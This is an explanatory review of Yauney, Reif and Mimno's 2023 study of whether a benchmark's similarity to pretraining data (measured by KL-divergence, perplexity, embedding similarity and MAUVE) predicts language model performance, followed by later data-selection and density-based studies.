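# Yauney, Reif and Mimno on whether similarity to training data explains language model performance

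## What is the similarity hypothesis, and how can similarity to training data be measured?

The similarity hypothesis is the claim that a language model does better on a task when the task's text more closely resembles the model's training data. Researchers have often used it to explain why a model does well on one test and badly on another. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the hypothesis in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They found that it held when they translated a single task into several languages, but not across standard English tests.

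Developers first train a language model to predict pieces of text from the words before or around them. This stage is called pretraining, and the very large body of text it uses is the pretraining data. The two public collections that matter most here are C4 and the Pile. C4 consists of English web pages filtered from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built the Pile, an 825 GiB collection, from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles.

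A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, used to score different models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, set out the now usual ways of running one. In zero-shot testing, the prompt (the text given to the model) contains an instruction and the question. Few-shot testing adds some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On a multiple-choice question, the tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate answers and counts the most probable one as its choice. Neither zero-shot nor few-shot testing trains the model further, so its pretraining data was a natural place to look for the reason it succeeds or fails.

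The similarity hypothesis has an aggregate form and an example-level form. The aggregate form predicts that a model should score higher on benchmark A than on benchmark B if A is closer to the pretraining data. However, the model may score higher on A simply because A is easier. The example-level form predicts that, within one benchmark, the model will more often correctly answer questions that resemble something in the pretraining data. This comparison removes much of the difference in difficulty, because questions in one benchmark mostly require the same sort of work.

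### Where researchers assumed it

The GPT-3 paper uses the idea to explain a result after the fact. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot (with solved examples in the prompt). On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, its score rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. Brown and colleagues tentatively took the size of that jump as a sign that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were "out-of-distribution" for GPT-3, meaning unlike its training text. They did not measure how similar the two were. The same jump could arise if the solved examples merely showed what form of answer the scoring accepts.

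Gao and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring dissimilarity from poor performance. To find which parts of the Pile were least like GPT-3's training text, they looked for the parts that GPT-3 predicted badly. Because some text is hard for any model to predict, they took the gap in GPT-3's prediction loss between each part and a sample of ordinary web text, then subtracted the same gap for a smaller model that they had trained on the Pile. The result was near zero for books and Wikipedia, as expected, since GPT-3's training data contained such text. By this measure, GPT-3 predicted research papers, court opinions and code poorly. A few results were puzzling, and Gao and colleagues called the number only a proxy for similarity. It also concerns how well a model predicts text, which is very close to what pretraining optimises. The hypothesis is less well supported for question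 answering, which is further from that objective.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, applied the idea to the wording of prompts. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, the model OPT 175B scored 40.9% with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with a request for the most accurate label. To explain such differences, they proposed that a prompt works better if it, or something like it, occurs often in the training data. They tried to check this directly, but found only 9 of their 108 prompts for the task word for word in OPT's training data. They therefore used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, as a stand-in for frequency.

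For the news task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, so more probable prompts tended to do much better. Most of the other correlations were also negative. For film reviews, however, OPT 175B tended to give the correct label a higher probability when the prompt had higher perplexity (a correlation of 0.35). Even the results that support the hypothesis compare different wordings of one task rather than different tasks, and they depend on the assumption that perplexity reflects what is in the training data.

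### What counts of numbers and names had shown

There was better evidence for a narrower claim, that models are more accurate at arithmetic with numbers that appear often in their training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occur in the Pile and then gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J-6B, a model trained on it. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less frequent. With two solved examples in the prompt, average accuracy on multiplication was 35.9%, but the gap between the most frequent tenth of the numbers and the least frequent tenth was 77.6 points. For addition the gap was 16.8 points. With enough examples in the prompt, the gap disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

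Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. Their caution seems right, because frequent numbers are often round, and round numbers may be easier to multiply.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on factual questions varies with the number of relevant pretraining documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count increased from 10 to 10,000. The count was a rough measure of relevance. In a sample of 300 question–document pairs, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and a further 27% contained something relevant.

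Questions about obscure things do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who had the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for part of the drop, but the pattern is what one would expect if removing the documents caused it.

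Later studies support the frequency effect. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) found that accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers they had verified in 51 or more training documents as on questions with 1–5 such documents. Their smallest models, at 561 million parameters, showed no such effect, but they answered under 2% of the questions correctly, so there was little room for one to appear. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong link between the frequency of a fact and its recall across languages, visible from early in training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo (2025) linked how often two names occur together to how a model stores the relation between them.

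All of these counts concern the key terms in a question and its answer. When Kandpal and colleagues counted documents with only the question's entity, or only the answer's, the correlation with accuracy vanished for questions where the two rarely occurred together. So a document about Dante can closely resemble the question without helping to answer it. Yauney, Reif and Mimno took up the separate, broader question of whether general resemblance matters.

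### The authors and their earlier project

Yauney was a doctoral student at Cornell University under David Mimno, and did the work as a student researcher at Google, where Emily Reif worked. Earlier in 2023, the three had used benchmarks to map what pretraining collections contain in a workshop project, *Probing Heterogeneous Pretraining Datasets with Small Curated Datasets*. They grouped pretraining documents into clusters and assigned each benchmark document to the nearest cluster. Many clusters received no benchmark documents, while others received documents from many benchmarks. That project used similarity to describe a collection. In the later paper, they asked whether similarity also predicts performance, which required them to define "similar", and they used six measures.

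### Comparing word counts

The simplest approach ignores meaning and compares how often each token occurs, a token being a word or a piece of one. Let $P(w)$ be the share of token $w$ in the pretraining data and $Q(w)$ its share in the task. The KL-divergence of the task from the pretraining data is

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w Q(w)\,\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they separate.

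In an invented example, a vocabulary has three tokens with pretraining shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A task with shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0, or about 0.03. A task that swaps the shares of the most common and rarest tokens, giving 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, has a divergence of about 1.17. If a task used a fourth token that never occurred in the pretraining data, the divergence would be infinite. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result, and Yauney and colleagues do not specify which direction they computed.

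They applied the measure to single tokens and to bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. For bigrams they used hashing, following *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023). This method assigns each bigram to one of 10,000 buckets and counts the bigrams in each bucket. Hashing keeps the table of counts small, but different bigrams can share a bucket, as "I love" and "love Montreal" do in an example from *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025).

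Counts of single tokens ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical counts. Bigram counts capture only a little of the order. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) add, in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, that counts of subword tokens mix real differences between texts with effects of how the tokenizer splits words, while longer sequences are too sparse to estimate well. They count whole words instead and use cross-entropy, which equals the KL-divergence plus a term that depends only on the benchmark. The two measures therefore rank training collections in the same order for any one benchmark. They may rank benchmarks differently when the collection is fixed, as it was in Yauney and colleagues' comparison.

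### Using the model's own probabilities

Perplexity needs no access to the pretraining data. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Input perplexity applies this to the question. The idea is that text like the training data should be easy to predict.

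Perplexity is only a rough measure of similarity to training data. Repetitive text is easy to predict whatever the model was trained on, and a phone number is hard to predict even for a model trained on millions of them. Perplexity also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 generally predicted the same text better than smaller ones.

Yauney and colleagues also computed the perplexity of the correct answer given the question. This is a slightly odd measure of similarity, because the model answers a multiple-choice question by choosing the option it assigns the highest probability. A low value partly reflects the model's success, so a correlation with accuracy would reveal little about the training data.

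### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with related content lie close together. Yauney and colleagues used Sentence-T5, a model that Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence-T5*, built to produce embeddings of sentences. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

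which is 1 when they point the same way. For each test example, Yauney and colleagues found the highest cosine similarity to *any* document in the pretraining data. An exact copy of the example in the pretraining data would give a value of 1, so the measure can also reveal leaked test questions.

The maximum, however, does not reflect quantity, since one close match among hundreds of millions of documents counts as much as ten thousand. The work on names and numbers suggests that quantity matters. The mean similarity to the 1,000 nearest documents partly addresses this, though in practice it was nearly interchangeable with the maximum (a correlation of 0.95). A more serious weakness of both measures is that one embedding represents a whole document. A single sentence that contains the answer may therefore hardly affect the embedding, while a document on the right topic can score high without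 containing the answer.

Cosine similarity and perplexity give a value for each example, and averaging these gives an aggregate value. The MAUVE score compares whole datasets from the start. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, devised it to compare machine-written with human-written text. The procedure is to embed all the texts, sort the embeddings into clusters, and record what share of each dataset falls into each cluster. This yields two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, which could be compared by KL-divergence except that it becomes infinite if one dataset has texts in a cluster where the other has none. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

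$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, with $c$ a scaling constant. The score is the area under it, which lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only for identical distributions.

MAUVE ignores differences within a cluster. It also penalises text in either dataset that has no match in the other, which suits its original purpose better than measuring similarity to training data. A benchmark entirely about bicycles would score low against the Pile even if the Pile contained a lot of text about bicycles, because most of the Pile is about other things.

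### The cost of searching everything

Yauney and colleagues computed KL-divergence and MAUVE using samples of 100,000 and 10,000 pretraining documents, respectively. The cosine measures required searching all of the pretraining data, because the nearest document to a test example could be anywhere in it. C4 has 365,049,127 documents, and each Sentence-T5 embedding has 768 numbers, so the search covered about 280 billion numbers for every test example. On a distributed database, this took 74 seconds per example for C4 and 90 seconds for the Pile. They therefore limited the cosine measures to 250 examples from each task in GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, and at most 100 from each task in BIG-bench Lite, a more varied and difficult set.

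## What did Yauney, Reif and Mimno find?

Yauney and colleagues first tested one task in several languages, where similarity should matter if it matters at all. They then compared different English tasks, and finally individual questions within a task. Only the multilingual experiment favoured the hypothesis that similarity to training data explains performance. In the abstract of a workshop version presented earlier in 2023, they reported no correlation and did not mention translated tasks.

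They used three main models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, and T5 v1.1 XL was trained only on C4. Flan-T5 XL is a version of T5 further trained on instructions for over 1,800 tasks. These models were modest even in 2023, and current ones are far stronger.

Tasks differ in their number of answer options, so Yauney and colleagues rescaled accuracy to give 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result. With two options, an accuracy of 75% becomes a normalised score of 50.

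### One task in several languages

The easier of the two multilingual tasks was to decide whether a post came from a Stack Exchange forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Yauney and Mimno (2021) had introduced it in *Comparing Text Representations* as an intentionally easy problem. For the 2023 paper, Yauney, Reif and Mimno used Google Translate to translate 1,000 English posts into Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Spanish and Swahili. Pythia then classified each version zero-shot. The English posts were much closer to the Pile than the translations were, as measured by the KL-divergence of single-token counts, and Pythia scored highest on them.

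On its own, this does little more than compare English with other languages. Yauney and colleagues note that the token counts do not allow fine comparisons among languages far from the Pile, so they made intermediate versions by translating only part of each text. Scores tended to fall smoothly as the translated share grew.

They found the same trend on XNLI, a harder task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has 2,490 validation examples in each of 15 languages. They translated the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each English example. Scores were low throughout, falling from roughly 20 to 5, which on a three-way choice is a drop in accuracy from about 47% to 37%. The trend was clearest for languages written in the Latin alphabet, which Pythia's tokenizer handles well, but the others behaved similarly.

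Keeping the task fixed removes the main rival explanation, that some tasks are harder than others. But translation changes more than similarity, because Google Translate makes mistakes and a post that switches language halfway through is odd in any language. The experiment shows that performance drops when the text becomes as different from the training data as another language is, which few people would have doubted. It doesn't show whether one English task is easier than another because it is closer to the training data.

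### Different tasks

To test that, Yauney and colleagues used BIG-bench Lite, which has 18 multiple-choice tasks and 6 that require the model to write text. The tasks include guessing a film from emoji, spotting logical fallacies and naming the language of a text. They left out the writing tasks because Pythia and T5 scored no higher than 0 on any of them. They also dropped two tasks, in Russian and Persian, that T5's tokenizer could not process. This was hard to avoid, but it removed tasks that, judging by the multilingual experiment, were probably far from the pretraining data.

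Probably 16 tasks remained, though the paper is slightly unclear on this. It states that the comparison between tasks also excluded one called winowhy, which would leave 15. But its charts show 17 tasks, including winowhy, and the printed p-values fit 16 tasks but not 15.

For each measure and model, the authors calculated Spearman's rank correlation. This involves ranking the $n$ tasks by similarity and again by score. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of task $i$, and there are no ties, then

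$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five tasks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by similarity and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by score. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

A low KL-divergence or perplexity means high similarity, so the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation for those measures and a positive one for the others.

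| Measure | Predicted sign | Pythia, zero-shot | T5, zero-shot | T5, two-shot | Flan-T5, zero-shot | Flan-T5, two-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram KL-divergence | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.67 | −0.64 |
| MAUVE score | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Maximum cosine similarity | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.26 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Mean cosine similarity | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
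| Input perplexity | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correct-answer perplexity | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Most of these correlations are weak, and 11 of the 30 have the wrong sign. The largest of the 11 is the 0.44 for Pythia, which tended to score higher on tasks where it gave the correct answers a *lower* probability. This can happen because a model chooses the most probable option, however low its probability. The correlation may also be due to chance (p = 0.085).

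A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if no real correlation exists. Researchers often count a result as significant when its p-value is below 0.05. But with 30 independent tests and no real correlations, there would be a 79% chance of at least one such result. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Six measures and five model settings make 30 tests, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, and none of the correlations met it.

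The two correlations that came closest were between bigram KL-divergence and Flan-T5's scores, with p-values of 0.005 (zero-shot) and 0.007 (two-shot). No other p-value in the table was below 0.05. If the tests were independent and no real correlation existed, a table of 30 would contain a p-value of 0.005 or lower about 14% of the time. So the result is suggestive but could easily be luck.

This result is harder to dismiss because Flan-T5 was also the best-performing model, and when a model does well on some tasks, there is more variation for similarity to explain. But Flan-T5's training went well beyond C4. A benchmark whose word pairs resemble C4's might also resemble the 1,800 instruction tasks, and training on those tasks could be the real reason for the high score. Yauney and colleagues suggest only that, if the correlations held in a more targeted test, measures based on text would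 look more promising than those based on embeddings or perplexity.

They repeated the analysis with Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relationship is to a straight line. No correlation passed the corrected threshold this time either. The correlation between bigram KL-divergence and Flan-T5's zero-shot score weakened to −0.55, while the contrary result for Pythia strengthened to 0.58.

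### What 16 tasks could have detected

The correction reduces the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real correlation. *Predictive Data Calibration for Linear Correlation Significance Testing* (2022) points out that power falls as the number of tests grows, and that ignoring dependence between tests may add false negatives. The 30 tests here were far from independent, because two of the three models are versions of T5 and the two cosine measures are nearly interchangeable. Bonferroni was therefore probably stricter than necessary.

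Yauney and colleagues acknowledge the loss of power, but they do not calculate it. The following figures are approximations that do not come from their paper, and they assume 16 tasks:

- A correlation has to exceed about 0.72, in either direction, to pass the corrected threshold. That is why −0.67 fails.
- If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be an important finding, the test would detect it only about one time in nine.
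- To have a four-in-five chance of detection, the true correlation would need to be about 0.8. For a true correlation of 0.5, the same chance would require nearly 60 tasks.

Removing the correction would not help much. In a single test at the 0.05 threshold, a correlation still has to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the test would miss a true correlation of that size about half the time. Yauney and colleagues also tried the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which they describe as sacrificing less power, and found nothing significant. But with 30 tests, this procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni only when at least four p-values are small, and the table has two.

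The uncertainty around each correlation is correspondingly large. Pythia's correlation of −0.06 for bigram KL-divergence is compatible with a true value from about −0.55 to 0.45, and Flan-T5's −0.67 with one from about −0.9 to −0.2. The table is therefore enough to rule out a very strong and general relationship, but not to distinguish a moderate one from none.

Pythia's low scores are a further problem. Its normalised scores on these tasks were between about −20 and 20, where 0 is chance. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024), Yauney and Mimno later studied how easily such scores arise by luck. They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on a slightly different set of 16 BIG-bench Lite tasks. For each setting, they tried up to 200 prompts and compared the best prompt's score with the best score from an equal number of random guessers. Of the results that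 beat the usual chance level, 16% did not beat this stricter baseline. The figure was 22% when they ran the models in a compressed form.

The 2023 paper did not pick the best of 200 prompts, so those percentages do not apply to it, but the small size of some of its tasks still matters. The two smallest had 32 and 46 questions. On a two-option task with 46 questions, a model that only guesses will typically score within about 15 points of 0 on the normalised scale. Much of the variation in Pythia's scores could be this kind of noise, which will not correlate with similarity however well one measures similarity.

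### Single questions

Comparing questions within one task avoids many of these problems, because even the smallest task has more questions than BIG-bench Lite has tasks.

Yauney and colleagues found no BIG-bench Lite task in which the questions Pythia answered correctly were significantly closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. The results were much the same when they compared T5's answers with C4. They also divided each task's questions into four groups by similarity, and Pythia was not consistently more accurate on the most similar group.

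This is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks, since the result repeats across 17 tasks and two collections. It could still miss a modest effect, because each task had at most 100 questions, split into four groups of no more than about 25. With groups of 25, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 14 percentage points when the model gets half the questions right. The similarities also fell in a narrow range, mostly between 0.85 and 1, so even the "dissimilar" questions had a fairly close neighbour by this measure.

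Models with only pretraining did no better than chance on GLUE, the older set of language-understanding tests, so the researchers instead used a T5 model with 3 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on GLUE, meaning trained further on its solved examples. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a film review is positive. The model was no more accurate on test examples that were more similar to C4, or even on those more similar to the GLUE training examples from which it had just learned the tasks.

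I'd expect a fine-tuned model to make few mistakes on such tasks, which leaves few wrong answers to compare.

### Morning or afternoon

Yauney and colleagues also wanted to show that a task can use familiar language and still be hard. They reused the Stack Exchange posts and their translations, but asked Pythia whether the author had posted before or after noon. Because the texts were the same, their similarity to the Pile was nearly unchanged, but accuracy fell to chance.

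This shows that similarity is not sufficient for good performance, but it is a fairly weak counterexample because the posts may contain no usable clue to the time of day. Yauney and Mimno had already found signs of this in 2021, when they measured how well different labels lined up with patterns in the words of the posts. The forum labels lined up far better than random labels, but the morning-or-afternoon labels lined up worse than every set of random labels they sampled. If the answer is not in the text, no training data could make the task easy, and a supporter of the similarity hypothesis could reasonably reply that it was only meant to apply to tasks that a model can do. A better counterexample would be a task that closely resembles the pretraining data and that people can solve from the text, but that the model still fails.

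### The measures disagree

The last result may be the most damaging to the hypothesis as people usually state it. If "similarity to the training data" were one property, different measures of it should rank the benchmarks in roughly the same order. Yauney and colleagues compared five of their measures, leaving out mean cosine similarity, separately for C4 and the Pile, and found no significant correlation between any pair.

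Half of the 20 correlations between similarity measures across the two collections have the wrong sign for two measures of the same thing. For example, MAUVE and maximum cosine similarity use the same Sentence-T5 embeddings, and higher values mean greater similarity on both, yet their correlation was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. One possible reason is that MAUVE gives lower scores to narrow benchmarks, even those with very close neighbours in the pretraining data.

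Some pairs of similarity measures did agree as expected. Benchmarks with higher cosine similarity to the Pile tended to have lower input perplexity (correlation −0.55, p = 0.028), and KL-divergence and MAUVE agreed weakly on both collections. The comparisons used about 16 tasks, so they could have missed moderate agreement. But anyone who explains a model's score by similarity has to say which measure they mean, because another could easily give the opposite result.

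### What the authors claim

Yauney and colleagues state that they "do not disprove the similarity hypothesis". They conclude that similarity is increasingly unlikely to be the single most important factor in this setting. Their statistics support this claim, which is much weaker than the claim that similarity has no effect.

They give several reasons why their experiments might have missed a real effect. GLUE and BIG-bench Lite may be so close to C4 and the Pile that the remaining differences hardly matter. Yauney and colleagues offered some support for this in their workshop poster on mapping pretraining data, where they described the benchmarks that shared a cluster as "diverse in theme but not in data representation". Similarity might also matter more above some model size, and they tested no models beyond the 7-billion-parameter scale. If a model fails or solves every task, its results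 cannot show whether similarity has any influence. Their measures also do not capture every way two texts can be alike.

All of these experiments test for correlations in finished models, so even a strong correlation across more benchmarks would not have shown that similarity *causes* good performance. Yauney and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by pretraining models on data chosen to be more or less similar to a particular task and seeing whether their performance changes.

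## Have later experiments confirmed or overturned the result?

Later experiments have not overturned the 2023 result, but they have shown that similarity to the pretraining data can matter a good deal. When researchers train new models on text that more closely resembles a chosen benchmark, scores on that benchmark usually rise. Yauney and colleagues, by contrast, mostly kept the training data fixed and compared benchmarks, which differ in difficulty as well as in similarity to that data.

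An invented rule shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that a model's score on any task is

$$\text{score} = 80 - \text{difficulty} + 20 \times \text{similarity}.$$

An easy task with difficulty 0 and similarity 0.2 scores 84, while a hard task with difficulty 40 and similarity 0.8 scores 56. If new training data raised each task's similarity by 0.2, each score would rise by 4 points. But someone who compared only the two original scores might conclude that similarity is harmful.

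Differences in difficulty can also hide the effect of similarity when many tasks are compared. Suppose difficulty varied independently of similarity, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and similarity had a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between similarity and score would then be only about 0.2, which a comparison of 16 tasks would almost certainly miss.

### Changing the pretraining data

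Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four collections of web text, using the same training settings for each, and compared each collection's word frequencies with those of ten benchmarks. They trained the largest models on C4 and two newer, more strictly filtered collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks that they chart for these models, accuracy was higher where the word frequencies matched more closely. C4 gave higher scores than the newer collections on HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a short description) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), where its word frequencies matched better, even though the newer collections have a better reputation.

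Their measure is almost the same as the single-token KL-divergence that Yauney and colleagues used, so the change in what they compared probably explains much of the difference in results.

Web collections differ in more than their word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single collection. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how each one affected the match to seven benchmarks, then trained models on equal amounts of text from the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents, or from all of them. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each stricter selection, by about 4 points in total, while the average on four other benchmarks showed no trend. The gain on FineWeb-Edu was 2.8 points. However, word matching did not rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic or non-English text.

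The largest experiment of this kind came from Apple. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 models to test a selection method called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking). They embedded a benchmark's training examples, rather than its test questions, together with 10 million web documents. They ranked the documents by similarity to each example and scored each document by its best rank. They then trained a small classifier to recognise high-scoring documents, applied it to the full collection of several trillion tokens, and usually kept the top 10% of the text.

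DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, needed 2.1 times as much computation as BETR to reach the same average accuracy (1.8 times on one web collection and 2.5 times on another). On each collection, BETR beat every other filter on nine of the ten benchmarks. The gains look smaller when measured in accuracy. On one collection, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 63.3% with no filter, 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline and 66.5% with BETR.

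A smaller experiment bears more directly on the similarity hypothesis. Mizrahi and colleagues selected training text for one benchmark at a time, trained a model on each selection, and tested each model on all ten benchmarks. The table gives accuracy (%) for three of these models and for one trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks.

| Training text selected for | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
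|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

On each benchmark, the model trained on text selected for it did best. The difference is very large on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects. A model trained on text selected for HellaSwag scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while one trained on text selected for MMLU got 53%. The pattern is much less clear when comparing one model's scores across benchmarks. The model trained on text selected for TriviaQA scored slightly higher on HellaSwag than on TriviaQA.

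Yauney and colleagues compared how the same model performs on different tasks. Their warning that similarity is a misleading explanation after the fact still applies when it is used to explain why a model does better on one benchmark than on another.

The benefit of matching also varied between benchmarks. Compared with no filtering, Mizrahi and colleagues cut computation by a factor of 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They suggest that matching works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. The invented rule gave similarity the same weight in every task, but if the actual weight varies this much, a correlation across tasks is even harder to find.

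The BETR study also tested models on benchmarks that were not used to select their training data. Models trained on text selected for 39 other benchmarks averaged 65.0% on the original ten, about the same as DCLM-Baseline. But models trained on text selected for the original ten scored 44.2% on the other benchmarks, below DCLM-Baseline's 46.3%. Much of BETR's advantage was therefore specific to the benchmarks it targeted.

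Selecting for similarity can also change the quality of the text. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected text that resembled a set of mathematics problems, the average score on the ten benchmarks rose from 56.0% to 60.4%, although most of those benchmarks have little to do with mathematics. Some of the gain must come from other properties of the selected text, perhaps because more of it explains things or answers questions. This is less of a problem for the single-benchmark results in the table, because text that was better in general should have raised the scores in every column.

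Yauney and colleagues suggested that similarity might matter more in larger models. The BETR results suggest the opposite, if anything. The best share of text to keep grew from the top 3% for small training runs to the top 30% for runs with a thousand times more computation, so larger models seem to need less strict matching. BETR still outperformed the other filters at every scale.

Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, trained small models with 51 million parameters on medical abstracts, patent texts or both. Their measure of similarity between training and evaluation data accounted for 80% of the variation in prediction loss. However, some kinds of text are harder to predict than others whatever the training data. Because the researchers pooled all the evaluation datasets in one analysis, they did not separate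 the effect of similarity from that of difficulty. They also measured prediction loss but not accuracy on questions.

### Explaining single test questions

We can't predict from this which questions a finished model will get right. In *LMD3*, partly a reply to Yauney and colleagues, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) took up that problem and argued that similarity could explain a significant part of performance "given the right measure and lens of analysis".

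Their measure was the density of training text around a question. Unlike the highest cosine similarity, it takes account of how many texts are close. For a question with embedding $x_q$ and training texts with embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the kernel density estimate is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x_q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x_i, x_q).$$

The kernel $K_h$ gives each training text a weight that shrinks with its distance from the question, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how fast it shrinks. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-d^2/2h^2}$ for a text at distance $d$. A text at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.61 with a bandwidth of 0.5, but only about 0.000004 with a bandwidth of 0.1, so practically only near-copies count with the narrower bandwidth. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used both bandwidths, the narrow one mainly to detect leaked questions.

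They also divided the Pile into about 3.5 billion segments of roughly 50 words. This should avoid some of the weakness of whole-document embeddings, but they did not test whether it made a difference.

In a controlled experiment, they wrote three paraphrases of each of 1,000 MMLU test questions. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ordinary MMLU training data mixed with some of the paraphrases, exact copies of the questions, or both. Paraphrases raised accuracy on the questions they came from, and exact copies raised it further. Density also predicted accuracy (p < 0.001). The measure can therefore detect planted near-copies, which is much easier than explaining ordinary performance.

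The results for ordinary pretraining data were weaker. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B, one of the models in the 2023 study, and measured its perplexity instead of its accuracy. For random segments of the Pile, perplexity fell as density rose, but only when they calculated density from the 1,000 nearest segments alone. When they used a random sample of segments, perplexity rose slightly with density, though the trend was noisy. They explain that a text with a small average distance to random texts may not be close to any particular text. The choice of segments matters a great deal because the random sample far outweighs the 1,000 neighbours in the full estimate, which covers 3.5 billion segments.

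For MMLU questions, density was not reliably related to the perplexity of the question (p = 0.95). The perplexity of the correct answer fell slightly as density rose (p < 0.001), but with 14,042 questions even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Such a small change in probability may also leave accuracy unchanged. *LMD3* conflicts with the 2023 result less than its framing suggests, because it found a small effect on perplexity in a large sample, while Yauney and colleagues found no effect on accuracy in small ones.

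Two newer studies of individual test items give mixed evidence. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, altered the wording of test items and found that models depend on how much the wording overlaps with their pretraining data. This dependence was weaker for tasks about the form of language, such as grammar.

Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, found almost no effect of similarity in models trained on molecules written as strings of characters. They tested these models on 64 datasets of molecular properties, such as toxicity. Pretraining helped about as much on molecules unlike those in the pretraining data as on molecules close to them. Similarity between the pretraining task and the later task also did not predict which combinations would work well.

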